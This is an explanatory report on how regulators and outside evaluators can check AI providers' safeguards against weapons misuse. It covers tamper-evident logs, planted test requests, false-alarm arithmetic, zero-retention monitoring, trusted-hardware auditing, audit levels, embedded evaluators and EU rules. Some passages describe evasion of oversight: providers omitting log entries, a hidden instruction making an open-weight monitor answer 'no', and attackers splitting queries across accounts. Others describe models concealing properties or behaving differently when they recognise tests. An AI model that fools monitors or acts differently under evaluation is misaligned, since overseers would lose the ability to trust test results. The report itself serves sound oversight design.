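Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log, each with valid proofs. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, has other parties check a log's operation and add their own signatures, and lets them keep copies. An AI provider could have the regulator and an outside evaluator both sign each day's root, which would prevent the provider from giving them different roots.

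### Unaltered but incomplete

A Merkle tree protects only the entries that the provider puts into it. The provider can leave out a conversation or record a false decision before publishing the root, and every later proof will still work.

An evaluator can check for missing log entries by planting requests. It opens ordinary accounts, sends requests at random times and keeps a private list of them. After the provider publishes the root for that period, the evaluator hands over the list and asks for an inclusion proof for each request. If the provider saw the list before publishing the root, it could add any missing entries.

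As with random inspection of traffic, an evaluator who plants 300 requests has about a 95 per cent chance ($1-0.99^{300}$) of catching a provider that drops 1 per cent of log entries at random. If the provider drops only 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 planted requests to raise it to 95 per cent again.

This assumes that the company can't recognise the planted requests. If it spots half of them and logs those, only 150 useful ones remain, and the chance of exposure falls to 78 per cent. If it spots nine in ten, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Evaluators therefore need accounts with a plausible history and payment details that can't be traced to them.

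A company with something to hide would drop embarrassing log entries rather than random ones, such as conversations in which the model helped someone it should have refused. Planting harmless questions, such as ones about cooking, would not reveal this, however many were planted. The planted requests must include some that the filters should flag and some that get past them. A red team that keeps working after release can supply these. They also test the monitoring, because the evaluator can record how many led to a flag, how long a reviewer took to look at them, and whether the account stayed open.

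Gloria Z describes a check that also covers real users' traffic. All encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, where an auditor picks packets at random. The provider must prove that each chosen packet belongs to an entry already in the tree, then repeat the computation in protected hardware to show that the entry is accurate. Records of electricity use can expose undeclared machines, but they can't reveal ten missing conversations among 100 million, and those ten could be the only ones in which the model helped someone build a weapon.

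### Why nearly every flag is false

Even a complete log leaves the provider with the job of finding dangerous conversations among a huge number of harmless ones. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, ten of them truly dangerous. Its monitoring catches all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. The share of flags that are real is then

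$$\frac{10}{10+0.001\times 99{,}999{,}990}\approx\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The monitoring correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless conversations but still produces about 100,000 false alarms a day. If each takes five minutes to review, the provider needs more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. They would see thousands of false alarms for each real case, and would probably start dismissing flags quickly. Planted requests can also measure how often reviewers dismiss flags they should have acted on.

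A second, more careful automated check could reduce the false alarms. If it cleared 99 per cent of them and kept nine of the ten real cases, about 1,000 flags would remain, roughly 1 in 110 would be real, and eleven people could read them all. The second check may well do worse than that, because the conversations that the first filter wrongly flagged, such as a virologist's ordinary work, will tend to be the hardest to tell apart from real cases.

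Looking at accounts instead of single conversations helps far more. Suppose the service has 100 million users with 30 conversations a month each, and ten of these users are planning an attack. The monitoring now catches only one dangerous conversation in five, and a person reviews any account with at least three flags in a month. An attacker's account reaches three flags with a probability of about 96 per cent. For an honest user, the probability is

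$$\sum_{k=3}^{30}\binom{30}{k}0.001^k\,0.999^{30-k}\approx 0.000004,$$

or about 400 honest users a month. Roughly 1 flagged account in 40 is real, even though the monitoring misses most of what the attackers write.

This calculation underestimates false alarms because it treats an honest user's flags as independent. A virologist may trigger a flag in every second conversation, and if one user in 10,000 does similar work, 10,000 honest accounts would be flagged repeatedly each month. Reviewers would then mostly be judging scientists, and Anthropic's September cases show how hard it is to tell from a conversation what a scientist intends. Attackers can also evade the count by spreading their questions over several accounts, unless the provider can link those accounts.

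### "We found no misuse"

A model may have been misused even if the provider's reviewers find nothing. Let $s$ be the chance that the monitoring and the reviewers together catch a given dangerous conversation. If misses are independent, the chance of missing all of $N$ such conversations is $(1-s)^N$. When $s$ is 50 per cent, a month with no detections is still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to four dangerous conversations. For an attacker who has a good jailbreak and knows that someone is watching, $s$ could be 5 per cent, and the same result would be consistent with up to 58.

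Reviewing random unflagged conversations is impractical. If ten in every 100 million involve misuse, someone would have to read about 30 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Planted requests are the only practical way to estimate $s$, and the estimate holds only for attackers who behave like the people who wrote the requests. A provider of this size therefore cannot show that no misuse occurred, but it can show what share of specified kinds of planted requests its monitoring caught and how it dealt with the real cases it found.

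### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

A provider can count flags per account only if it keeps some record between conversations, and many business customers have contracts that forbid it to keep their data. Under zero data retention, automated filters still check each request as it arrives, but the provider then discards the request, so it cannot link a series of harmless-looking questions from the same person.

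In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring data logs from its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days. In its August risk report, Anthropic called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule and saw a real risk to its business if competitors did not adopt it too.

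About a week after that report, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can act on it. The customer gets the full alert and may share the content to appeal. The system is for businesses and, according to Axios, does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

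*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a monitoring scheme that Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies, many of them in regulated industries. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff review them, so no Anthropic employee has to.

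The scheme was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 and two earlier versions with zero retention for their internal applications. The real-time filters stay on, but for these customers Anthropic appears to have given up, at least temporarily, the monitoring across requests that it called essential in August.

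OpenAI's documentation for developers and Anthropic's privacy pages fill in the rest of the picture.

| Arrangement | What happens to the data |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, chats flagged as breaking its usage policy | Anthropic keeps the text for up to 2 years and the classifier's scores for up to 7 |
| Anthropic, most capable models by default | Anthropic keeps everything for at least 30 days, then deletes it unless an investigation or the law requires more |
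| OpenAI's programming interface by default | OpenAI keeps monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI stores encrypted content, and its staff may not read it unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged content from particular customers, and have people read it, to investigate or prevent severe risks |

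Anthropic applies the same 2-year and 7-year periods to its commercial products.

### What these rules mean for weapons

A 30-day retention period is short for this hazard, because Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a project takes 90 days, the provider can never review more than a third of it at once, apart from conversations it has already flagged. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak can search only the last month's traffic for people who used it. If an attack came to light a year later, investigators could not check unflagged conversations to see whether a model had helped. The provider could keep the hashes for years at little cost, but they would show only that the conversations had taken place.

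Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if the customer is a bank and the suspect is one of its employees, because the bank knows its staff and has a strong interest in catching them. But if the customer is a small company that someone set up to get access, the alerts go to the suspect. The protection then depends on how carefully the provider vets customers before offering them the scheme, so a regulator should ask for the vetting rules and the number of applicants turned away. OpenAI's version is somewhat safer here because OpenAI also receives a signal, but its staff have to judge an account from a category and a severity, and most flagged accounts may belong to honest scientists.

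Both schemes also make an outside check harder. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says OpenAI's design is entirely feasible but verifying it is the difficult part. He adds that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. To find out whether the monitoring worked, an inspector might have to ask hundreds of companies for access to their cloud accounts, and few would have any duty to agree.

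OpenAI and Anthropic announced their schemes without giving a false-alarm rate or the share of misuse they catch. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to signs of biological risk. It recommends that providers set up processes for monitoring and escalation after release, and that they also assess trusted-access programmes, which get less consistent attention than ordinary deployment. Companies could make a good start, without exposing any conversations, by publishing their detection rate for planted requests and the usual time from flag to human review.

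### An auditor in a box

The "auditor in a box", a design from July 2026, is meant to let outsiders check private logs without reading them. It runs an open-weight language model inside a trusted execution environment, which is isolated hardware that can attest to what it runs. For monitoring, it works in four steps.

1. The customer and the provider agree on a plan that fixes which questions the provider may ask about the conversations and what form the answers take. Both sign it.
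2. The environment creates a pair of keys. It publishes the one that encrypts, along with its attestation, and keeps the one that decrypts.
3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version, which it cannot read.
4. To monitor, the provider submits a question. The environment checks it against the plan, rejects it if it is out of scope, and otherwise decrypts the logs, runs the model on them and releases only the agreed answer.

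The plan can limit the answer to a single yes or no. A provider could ask whether an account's last 30 days of conversations resemble work on a biological weapon without learning anything about the user's health or politics. This improves on a contract, because the program that searches for weapons work could just as easily search for political opinions, and the customer normally can't see its instructions.

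The limit on answers also has a drawback. A single "yes" gives the provider no reasons, so someone still has to see the conversation before banning a scientist's account or calling the police. The designers propose an appeal inside the box, arguing that a wrongly flagged person must have some evidence that clears them. They conclude that the model can be more sensitive and raise more false alarms. That seems wrong for weapons. With 100,000 false alarms a day, appeals would overwhelm the system. A virologist also has no document that proves a lack of bad intent, and a careful attacker may have prepared one that appears to.

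Another weakness is that the model is open-weight. Both sides can inspect it, but an attacker can also practise on an identical copy until a hidden instruction in a conversation reliably makes the model answer "no". The designers suggest choosing at random among several models each time, or letting each side add a secret filter. Either would make the attack harder, but neither has been tested against a determined attacker yet. The public demonstration lets anyone sign in as either party and see the other's data, so it shows that the steps work together but not that the system is secure.

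Gloria Z, writing a month earlier about protected hardware in general, raises objections that also apply here. A provider could run undeclared machines, and outsiders have no good way to audit how manufacturers design and make the chips. The timing and volume of traffic can identify users even when the content is secret. The conversations also still exist in encrypted form, so a customer whose contract says "zero retention" would have to accept different terms.

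A recurring audit of the provider may be more useful to a regulator. An outside evaluator first spends time inside the company, learning how its systems fit together and deciding which questions matter, such as whether the filters ran on every request that week. The evaluator then turns the question into a program that runs in the box, which releases a single yes or no each week. Because the company could route traffic around the program, the evaluator has to return regularly to check that the program is still connected to the live service and to look for questions missed the first time.

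## Outside evaluators and auditors

Recurring checks of a company's logs need someone independent to run them. An outside evaluator tests a model, for example by measuring its uplift or how often it refuses, while an outside auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. A "frontier AI audit", as Brundage and colleagues use the term, combines both roles and requires deep access to non-public information.

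The difference between auditors and evaluators matters most when a company changes its own standard. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic says that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. An auditor who checked that claim against the current policy could truthfully confirm it, while an evaluator who measured the uplift would get the same figure under either wording. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies, which would make a change like this easier to notice.

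### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor can see and how much it accepts on the company's word. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Query access to several versions, with filters on or off, and written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, and any concealment |
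| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, safety cases, decision records and staff | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
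| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden copies without safeguards | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At level 2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, checks most or all of the safety case, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the model in service is the one it audited. Level 4, which is meant to satisfy even rival states checking each other, includes rewards for whistleblowers and destructive tests on samples of hardware.

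The eleven months in which Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' traffic are a useful test of this scale. A level 1 audit of the public service would probably have missed the gap, because the filters were working there. A level 2 audit would have found it only if the auditor happened to examine the contractor platforms. An auditor who examines 5 of a company's 20 routes to its model at random has a 25 per cent chance of including a single faulty route. A level 3 auditor, with continuous monitoring of every deployment, should have noticed the gap.

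Anthropic disclosed this gap itself, and nothing suggests that it was trying to deceive anyone, so even an honest company may need more than level 2 for its weapons safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. With little extra work, a level 2 auditor could get some of the benefit of level 3 by listing every route to the model and checking that the filters run on each one.

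### What more access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, access to information about it, and the time allowed for evaluation.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the model's replies, and sometimes its written reasoning. This is enough for much of the testing for weapons risks if the company also supplies a version that does not refuse and lets the evaluator switch off the filters. The written reasoning can help show whether the model gave a poor answer because it lacked the ability or because it withheld help. An evaluator who can test only the public product can do little of this, and limits on the number of requests may leave the sample too small.

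Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. Charnock and colleagues note that these probabilities make measurements less noisy. Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only text needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an answer. With the probabilities, the evaluator can choose an opening phrase $o$ that signals agreement, read off its probability, and have the model continue from it:

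$$P(\text{answer}) \ge P(o)\times P(\text{answer}\mid o).$$

If a particular opening to a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0002, and the model goes on to complete the answer half the time, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 1 in 10,000. The evaluator can estimate this lower bound from a few dozen continuations of the opening. The true chance may be higher because the model could also start a harmful answer in other ways.

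White-box access lets evaluators examine everything inside the model and train it further. Examining the internals can make their search for jailbreaks more efficient. Further training can reveal abilities the model did not show, which is especially relevant to a claim that the model cannot help people build weapons.

Evaluators can learn things from records and staff interviews that they can't learn from testing the model. An evaluator who sees the company's internal results can tell whether it published its worst run or its best one. Staff can explain how the company really made a release decision and which tests they had no time to run.

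Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues found that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week may be enough to find a jailbreak, since AISI's experts have often needed only hours, but the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks. Companies that want outside evidence on uplift have to invite evaluators long before launch, or the results will arrive after it.

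Charnock and colleagues think the fullest access may suit models whose abilities have jumped suddenly, and cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. Release decisions often depend on the results of weapons evaluations.

### What access costs in security

An evaluator given a model without safeguards has the access an attacker wants. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could misuse the model, and that an evaluator who has studied the filters could leak ways around them. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. People who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

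Attackers also target outside evaluators. In August 2026, METR, the non-profit that reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to a model without safeguards.

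Other industries already deal with these risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, records of every file opened, and reading rooms on the company's premises. An evaluator can also study a model's internals through a restricted interface without receiving the weights. These measures take staff time, which may be short just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage both the risks and the demand on staff. That seems right for weapons evaluations, because the most valuable access, to an unsafeguarded model on the company's own machines, does not require handing over the weights.

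### Why internal auditors are not enough

A company can also employ its own auditors, who check its controls and ideally report to the board instead of the managers in charge of those controls. They can see confidential material without negotiating access and stay long enough to learn how the systems fit together. A filter that does not run on some traffic is an ordinary control failure, and a good internal audit team might well find it sooner than an outside auditor would.

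But the company controls its internal auditors' budget and careers, and what the public learns from them. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so a launch can go ahead, and internal auditors could easily face the same pressure. Colleagues who have worked together for years also tend to share assumptions. Because internal auditors see only one company, they cannot tell whether its safeguards are unusually weak.

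Outsiders can still save time by building on internal work. Suppose internal auditors report 50 tests, of which 5 are wrong. An outsider who repeats 10 chosen at random has a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong one. The company must not know in advance which tests the outsider will repeat.

### Government testers

AISI belongs to the British government's science department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on fees from the companies it tests. Government testers can also use secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, which helps them decide which attackers a safeguard has to stop.

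Brundage and colleagues report that both bodies have found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. But the companies grant this access voluntarily, and it does not always cover the final product. For instance, AISI could not verify OpenAI's last round of changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in early 2025, and CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute later that year. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) interprets these changes as part of a move away from testing for catastrophic risks before release. But AISI has continued to publish how long its experts need to defeat biological safeguards, which is evidence against such a move for biological weapons, at least in Britain.

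A more lasting concern is that governments want their own countries' AI companies to succeed. Seth and Sankarapu list national competitiveness among the pressures that favour quick tests over thorough ones. A government body doesn't depend on the company for funding, but ministers may still prefer not to hear that a leading domestic company's model is unsafe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

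In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, when only the company's staff are using it. It also misses failures in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that does not cover every deployment. The gap in Anthropic's weapons filters was a failure of this kind.

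Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

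Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, the specialist in biological weapons, is therefore in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Until then, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than the same review from tier 2, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. SecureBio is competent, so a regulator could remove most of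 the problem by asking to receive its report directly.

METR also cannot check whether the monitoring caught real misuse, because it has neither access to customers' conversations nor a program that can search them and release only an agreed answer.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators and includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, all four assignments concern alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) or the systems that monitor it, so none is about weapons. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their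 own controls.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can access only selected models, data and records. That is still more than most outside testers get, and the same arrangement for biological safeguards would be clearly better than a week of queries.

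### Who controls the report

The companies publicly promised evaluators more independence than they first offered them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Yet on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

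Companies have legitimate trade secrets to protect, but some of these are facts a reader needs to judge the risk. For example, the number of people exempt from a filter could be commercially sensitive, but it is essential for estimating misuse. A workable rule is to let the company remove specific facts and have the evaluator state publicly how much each removal weakens the conclusion.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, comes close to this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The agreement is more restrictive about what Apollo learns from conversations with employees, which Apollo may publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This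 restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also stop Apollo from publishing an employee's disclosure that a safeguard is off, if that employee is the only source and OpenAI won't confirm it.

Even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish may soften a report in order to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out the Hugging Face investigation. Reuters reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, partly because they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

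Evaluators can keep earlier versions of their reviews public as a safeguard. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report and described the differences.

### Who chooses and who pays

Clubic reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible condition, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Even an organisation that takes no money from a company needs the company's permission for that access.

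Auditors also depend on AI companies for payment. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from each of five AI companies, and a critical report on one of them raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. The report then costs the auditor an expected $300,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have several sources of revenue, but few companies build the most capable models, so auditors have few clients to spread the risk over. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay.

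Donors could pay for many audits. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough for about 70 level 2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate. But METR plans to spend the money on its own research priorities, such as what AI systems can do autonomously, and donors can change their minds. A regulator should therefore not count on donations to fund weapons audits for years.

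Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks do not choose their examiners. In the United States, national banks pay fees to their federal regulator, which hires the examiners and decides where to send them. AI companies could pay for weapons audits in the same way. The evaluator would then depend on the regulator, not the company, for its next contract.

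Brundage and colleagues also propose a waiting period for people who move between auditing and working at an AI company, in either direction. They also propose standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient auditor, and a separate body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These rules would help even if the company still pays the auditor.

### Has practice moved beyond level 1?

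In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues said that current practice reached level 1 at most. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

METR's position at Anthropic now goes well beyond level 1. METR has access to staff and internal records similar to a level 2 auditor's, and its continuing presence resembles level 3. But level 3 also requires full access to every model and the authority to examine anything, and METR cannot see the architecture or customer data. Nobody has announced anything close to level 4.

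For weapons, the change is much smaller. SecureBio has reviewed the unredacted evidence in a risk report, and separately tests models before release. Together, these amount to roughly level 1, perhaps with a little of level 2. A company could truthfully say that it has independent evaluators with employee-level access, and a listener might wrongly assume that those evaluators had checked its claims about biological weapons.

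### Can outputs support a safety claim?

More access would not settle every dispute about evidence. Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests of a model's outputs, however careful, cannot establish some properties that laws and policies now address, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it.

Bayes' rule shows when this objection applies. After a model passes a test, the odds that it has a bad property are

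$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}.$$

If a bad model can conceal the property perfectly, it passes as often as a good one. The middle fraction is then 1, so the evaluator learns nothing from the test result.

Refusal is different because it is a behaviour, so a long run of refusals limits how high the failure rate can be on requests of that kind. Seth and Sankarapu say that tests of behaviour are often adequate for narrow, checkable claims, and they give the refusal of detailed help with biological weapons as an example.

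Their objection still matters for refusal if a model recognises tests, as Meta's Muse Spark often does, and refuses more readily during them.

Behavioural tests are weaker evidence for the claim that a model cannot help at all. Seth and Sankarapu say that behaviour cannot support claims about limits on catastrophic capability, although they accept behavioural evidence for "narrow capability bounds". They do not say exactly which category weapons uplift belongs to. The sensible reading is that success at a task proves that a model has an ability, but failure does not prove that it lacks one.

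### What evidence from internals would add

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a provider supports its refusal statistics with evidence from inside the model.

1. The provider states a claim that the evaluator can check on its own secret set of requests.
2. It supplies a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers and predicts whether a request is of the kind the model should refuse.
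3. It identifies parts of the model whose removal makes refusals drop.
4. It compares the model before and after safety training, to show that this mechanism came from the training.
5. The evaluator repeats all three analyses in a trusted execution environment, within a fixed computing budget and against minimum scores that an independent party set beforehand.
6. The evaluator publishes the outcome even if the analyses fail.

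The probe must have an AUROC of at least 0.95. A score of 0.95 means roughly that, given a random request of the relevant kind and a random other request, the probe ranks the relevant one higher 95 per cent of the time. That would be good evidence that the model represents the difference internally, but it would fall far short of showing that the model will refuse 999 in 1,000 harmful requests.

Seth and Sankarapu think agreement between the three analyses would be more convincing than any one alone. But if all three use requests that omit a route to harm, none of them will detect it. Seth and Sankarapu also recognise that publishing the location of the parts of the model that produce refusals would be dangerous, because an attacker would want to disable those parts. They consider probes and smaller experiments feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of analyses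 is not yet practical for the largest models.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying too heavily on evidence from a model's internals. It treats such evidence as one source among several, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people. The paper points out that society licenses surgeons without a theory of how a surgeon's mind works, relying instead on examinations, supervision and the power to withdraw the licence.

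A clinical study reported a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internals registered a hazard and how well its output responded. The same could happen with weapons. A probe might show that a model's internals register a request as dangerous even though the model answers it, so an evaluator would still have to look at the reply.

Konrad and colleagues want a deployment to meet six conditions, including monitoring, a named responsible party and a procedure for withdrawing the system. If $v_i$ is 1 when condition $i$ holds and 0 when it does not, the overall result is

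$$\min(v_1,\dots,v_6),$$

so a provider with excellent refusal tests and no plan for withdrawing its model would fail. That is a good rule for a hosted service. It does less for open-weight models, because Konrad and colleagues assign responsibility to whoever deploys the model, and someone who downloads one to build a weapon will not apply for authorisation.

Evaluators also cannot tell from the main model's internals whether the separate filters, identity checks and account bans work. If they suspect that the model is concealing an ability, retraining and retesting a copy that has no safeguards is a more direct check than a probe. An evaluator who can negotiate only one more kind of access should probably ask for that copy.

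## What the law demands and how regulators have acted

An evaluator invited by a company sees what the company agrees to show. A regulator can demand more, but only if a law gives it the power.

AI laws can impose four separate duties on a provider: to publish a safety policy, to follow it, to give evidence to an authority, and to have someone independent check that evidence. A provider can meet the first two by publishing a vague policy and following it. The credibility of its claim that its model does not help people build weapons therefore depends mostly on the last two duties and on the penalty for false statements.

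### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations falls into this group. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not mention weapons or specify how much testing is enough.

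A Code of Practice gives the details. Companies can sign it or, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter lists CBRN weapons among four risks that every signatory must assess. The two main documents signatories must write are a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out levels of risk and the safeguards planned for each, and a Model Report, which explains why the provider considers a particular model's risk acceptable. Signatories send both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publish summaries where necessary under the Code.

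A Model Report is close to a safety case. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets the Office see what a test looked like. Five samples are too few to confirm a refusal rate, because even if all five show a refusal, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

The Code also requires outside evaluators to test the model unless it is similar in safety to one already assessed, or the provider searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, signatories generally have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. As written, this is more than most companies have offered voluntarily.

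Companies also have to say who is responsible for the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code that divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Each role needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Regulators should then have someone to ask why the company accepted a given level of risk. However, the Code lets internal auditors do the assurance work, so a company can meet this part without hiring an outsider.

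### How much Europe leaves to the provider

In its October 2026 report on biological risk under the Act, GovAI finds that the rules give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document this risk and communicate it to the AI Office. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. One provider could measure uplift over internet search and another over a rival's model, and both could report "no significant uplift".

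GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Two of these concern monitoring after release and trusted-access programmes, which give selected users a more capable or less restricted model. The others ask providers to:

1. Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse and how they stand up to attack.
2. Match each capability threshold to a named response.
3. Report biological uplift in a standard format.

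A standard format would probably help a regulator most, if it specifies the baseline and requires a margin of error. Naming the response to each threshold in advance would make it harder for a company to cross one and only then decide what that means. Providers could adopt many of these recommendations now, but some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

Discretion also has advantages, because test methods are changing quickly. A format fixed in 2025 might have locked in multiple-choice tests that models now pass easily. The AI Office could avoid this by fixing only the parts that should not vary between companies, such as the baseline, the number of participants, the version tested and the confidence interval.

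Signing the Code is also optional, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Commission still draws on the Code when it judges what non-signatories do instead.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

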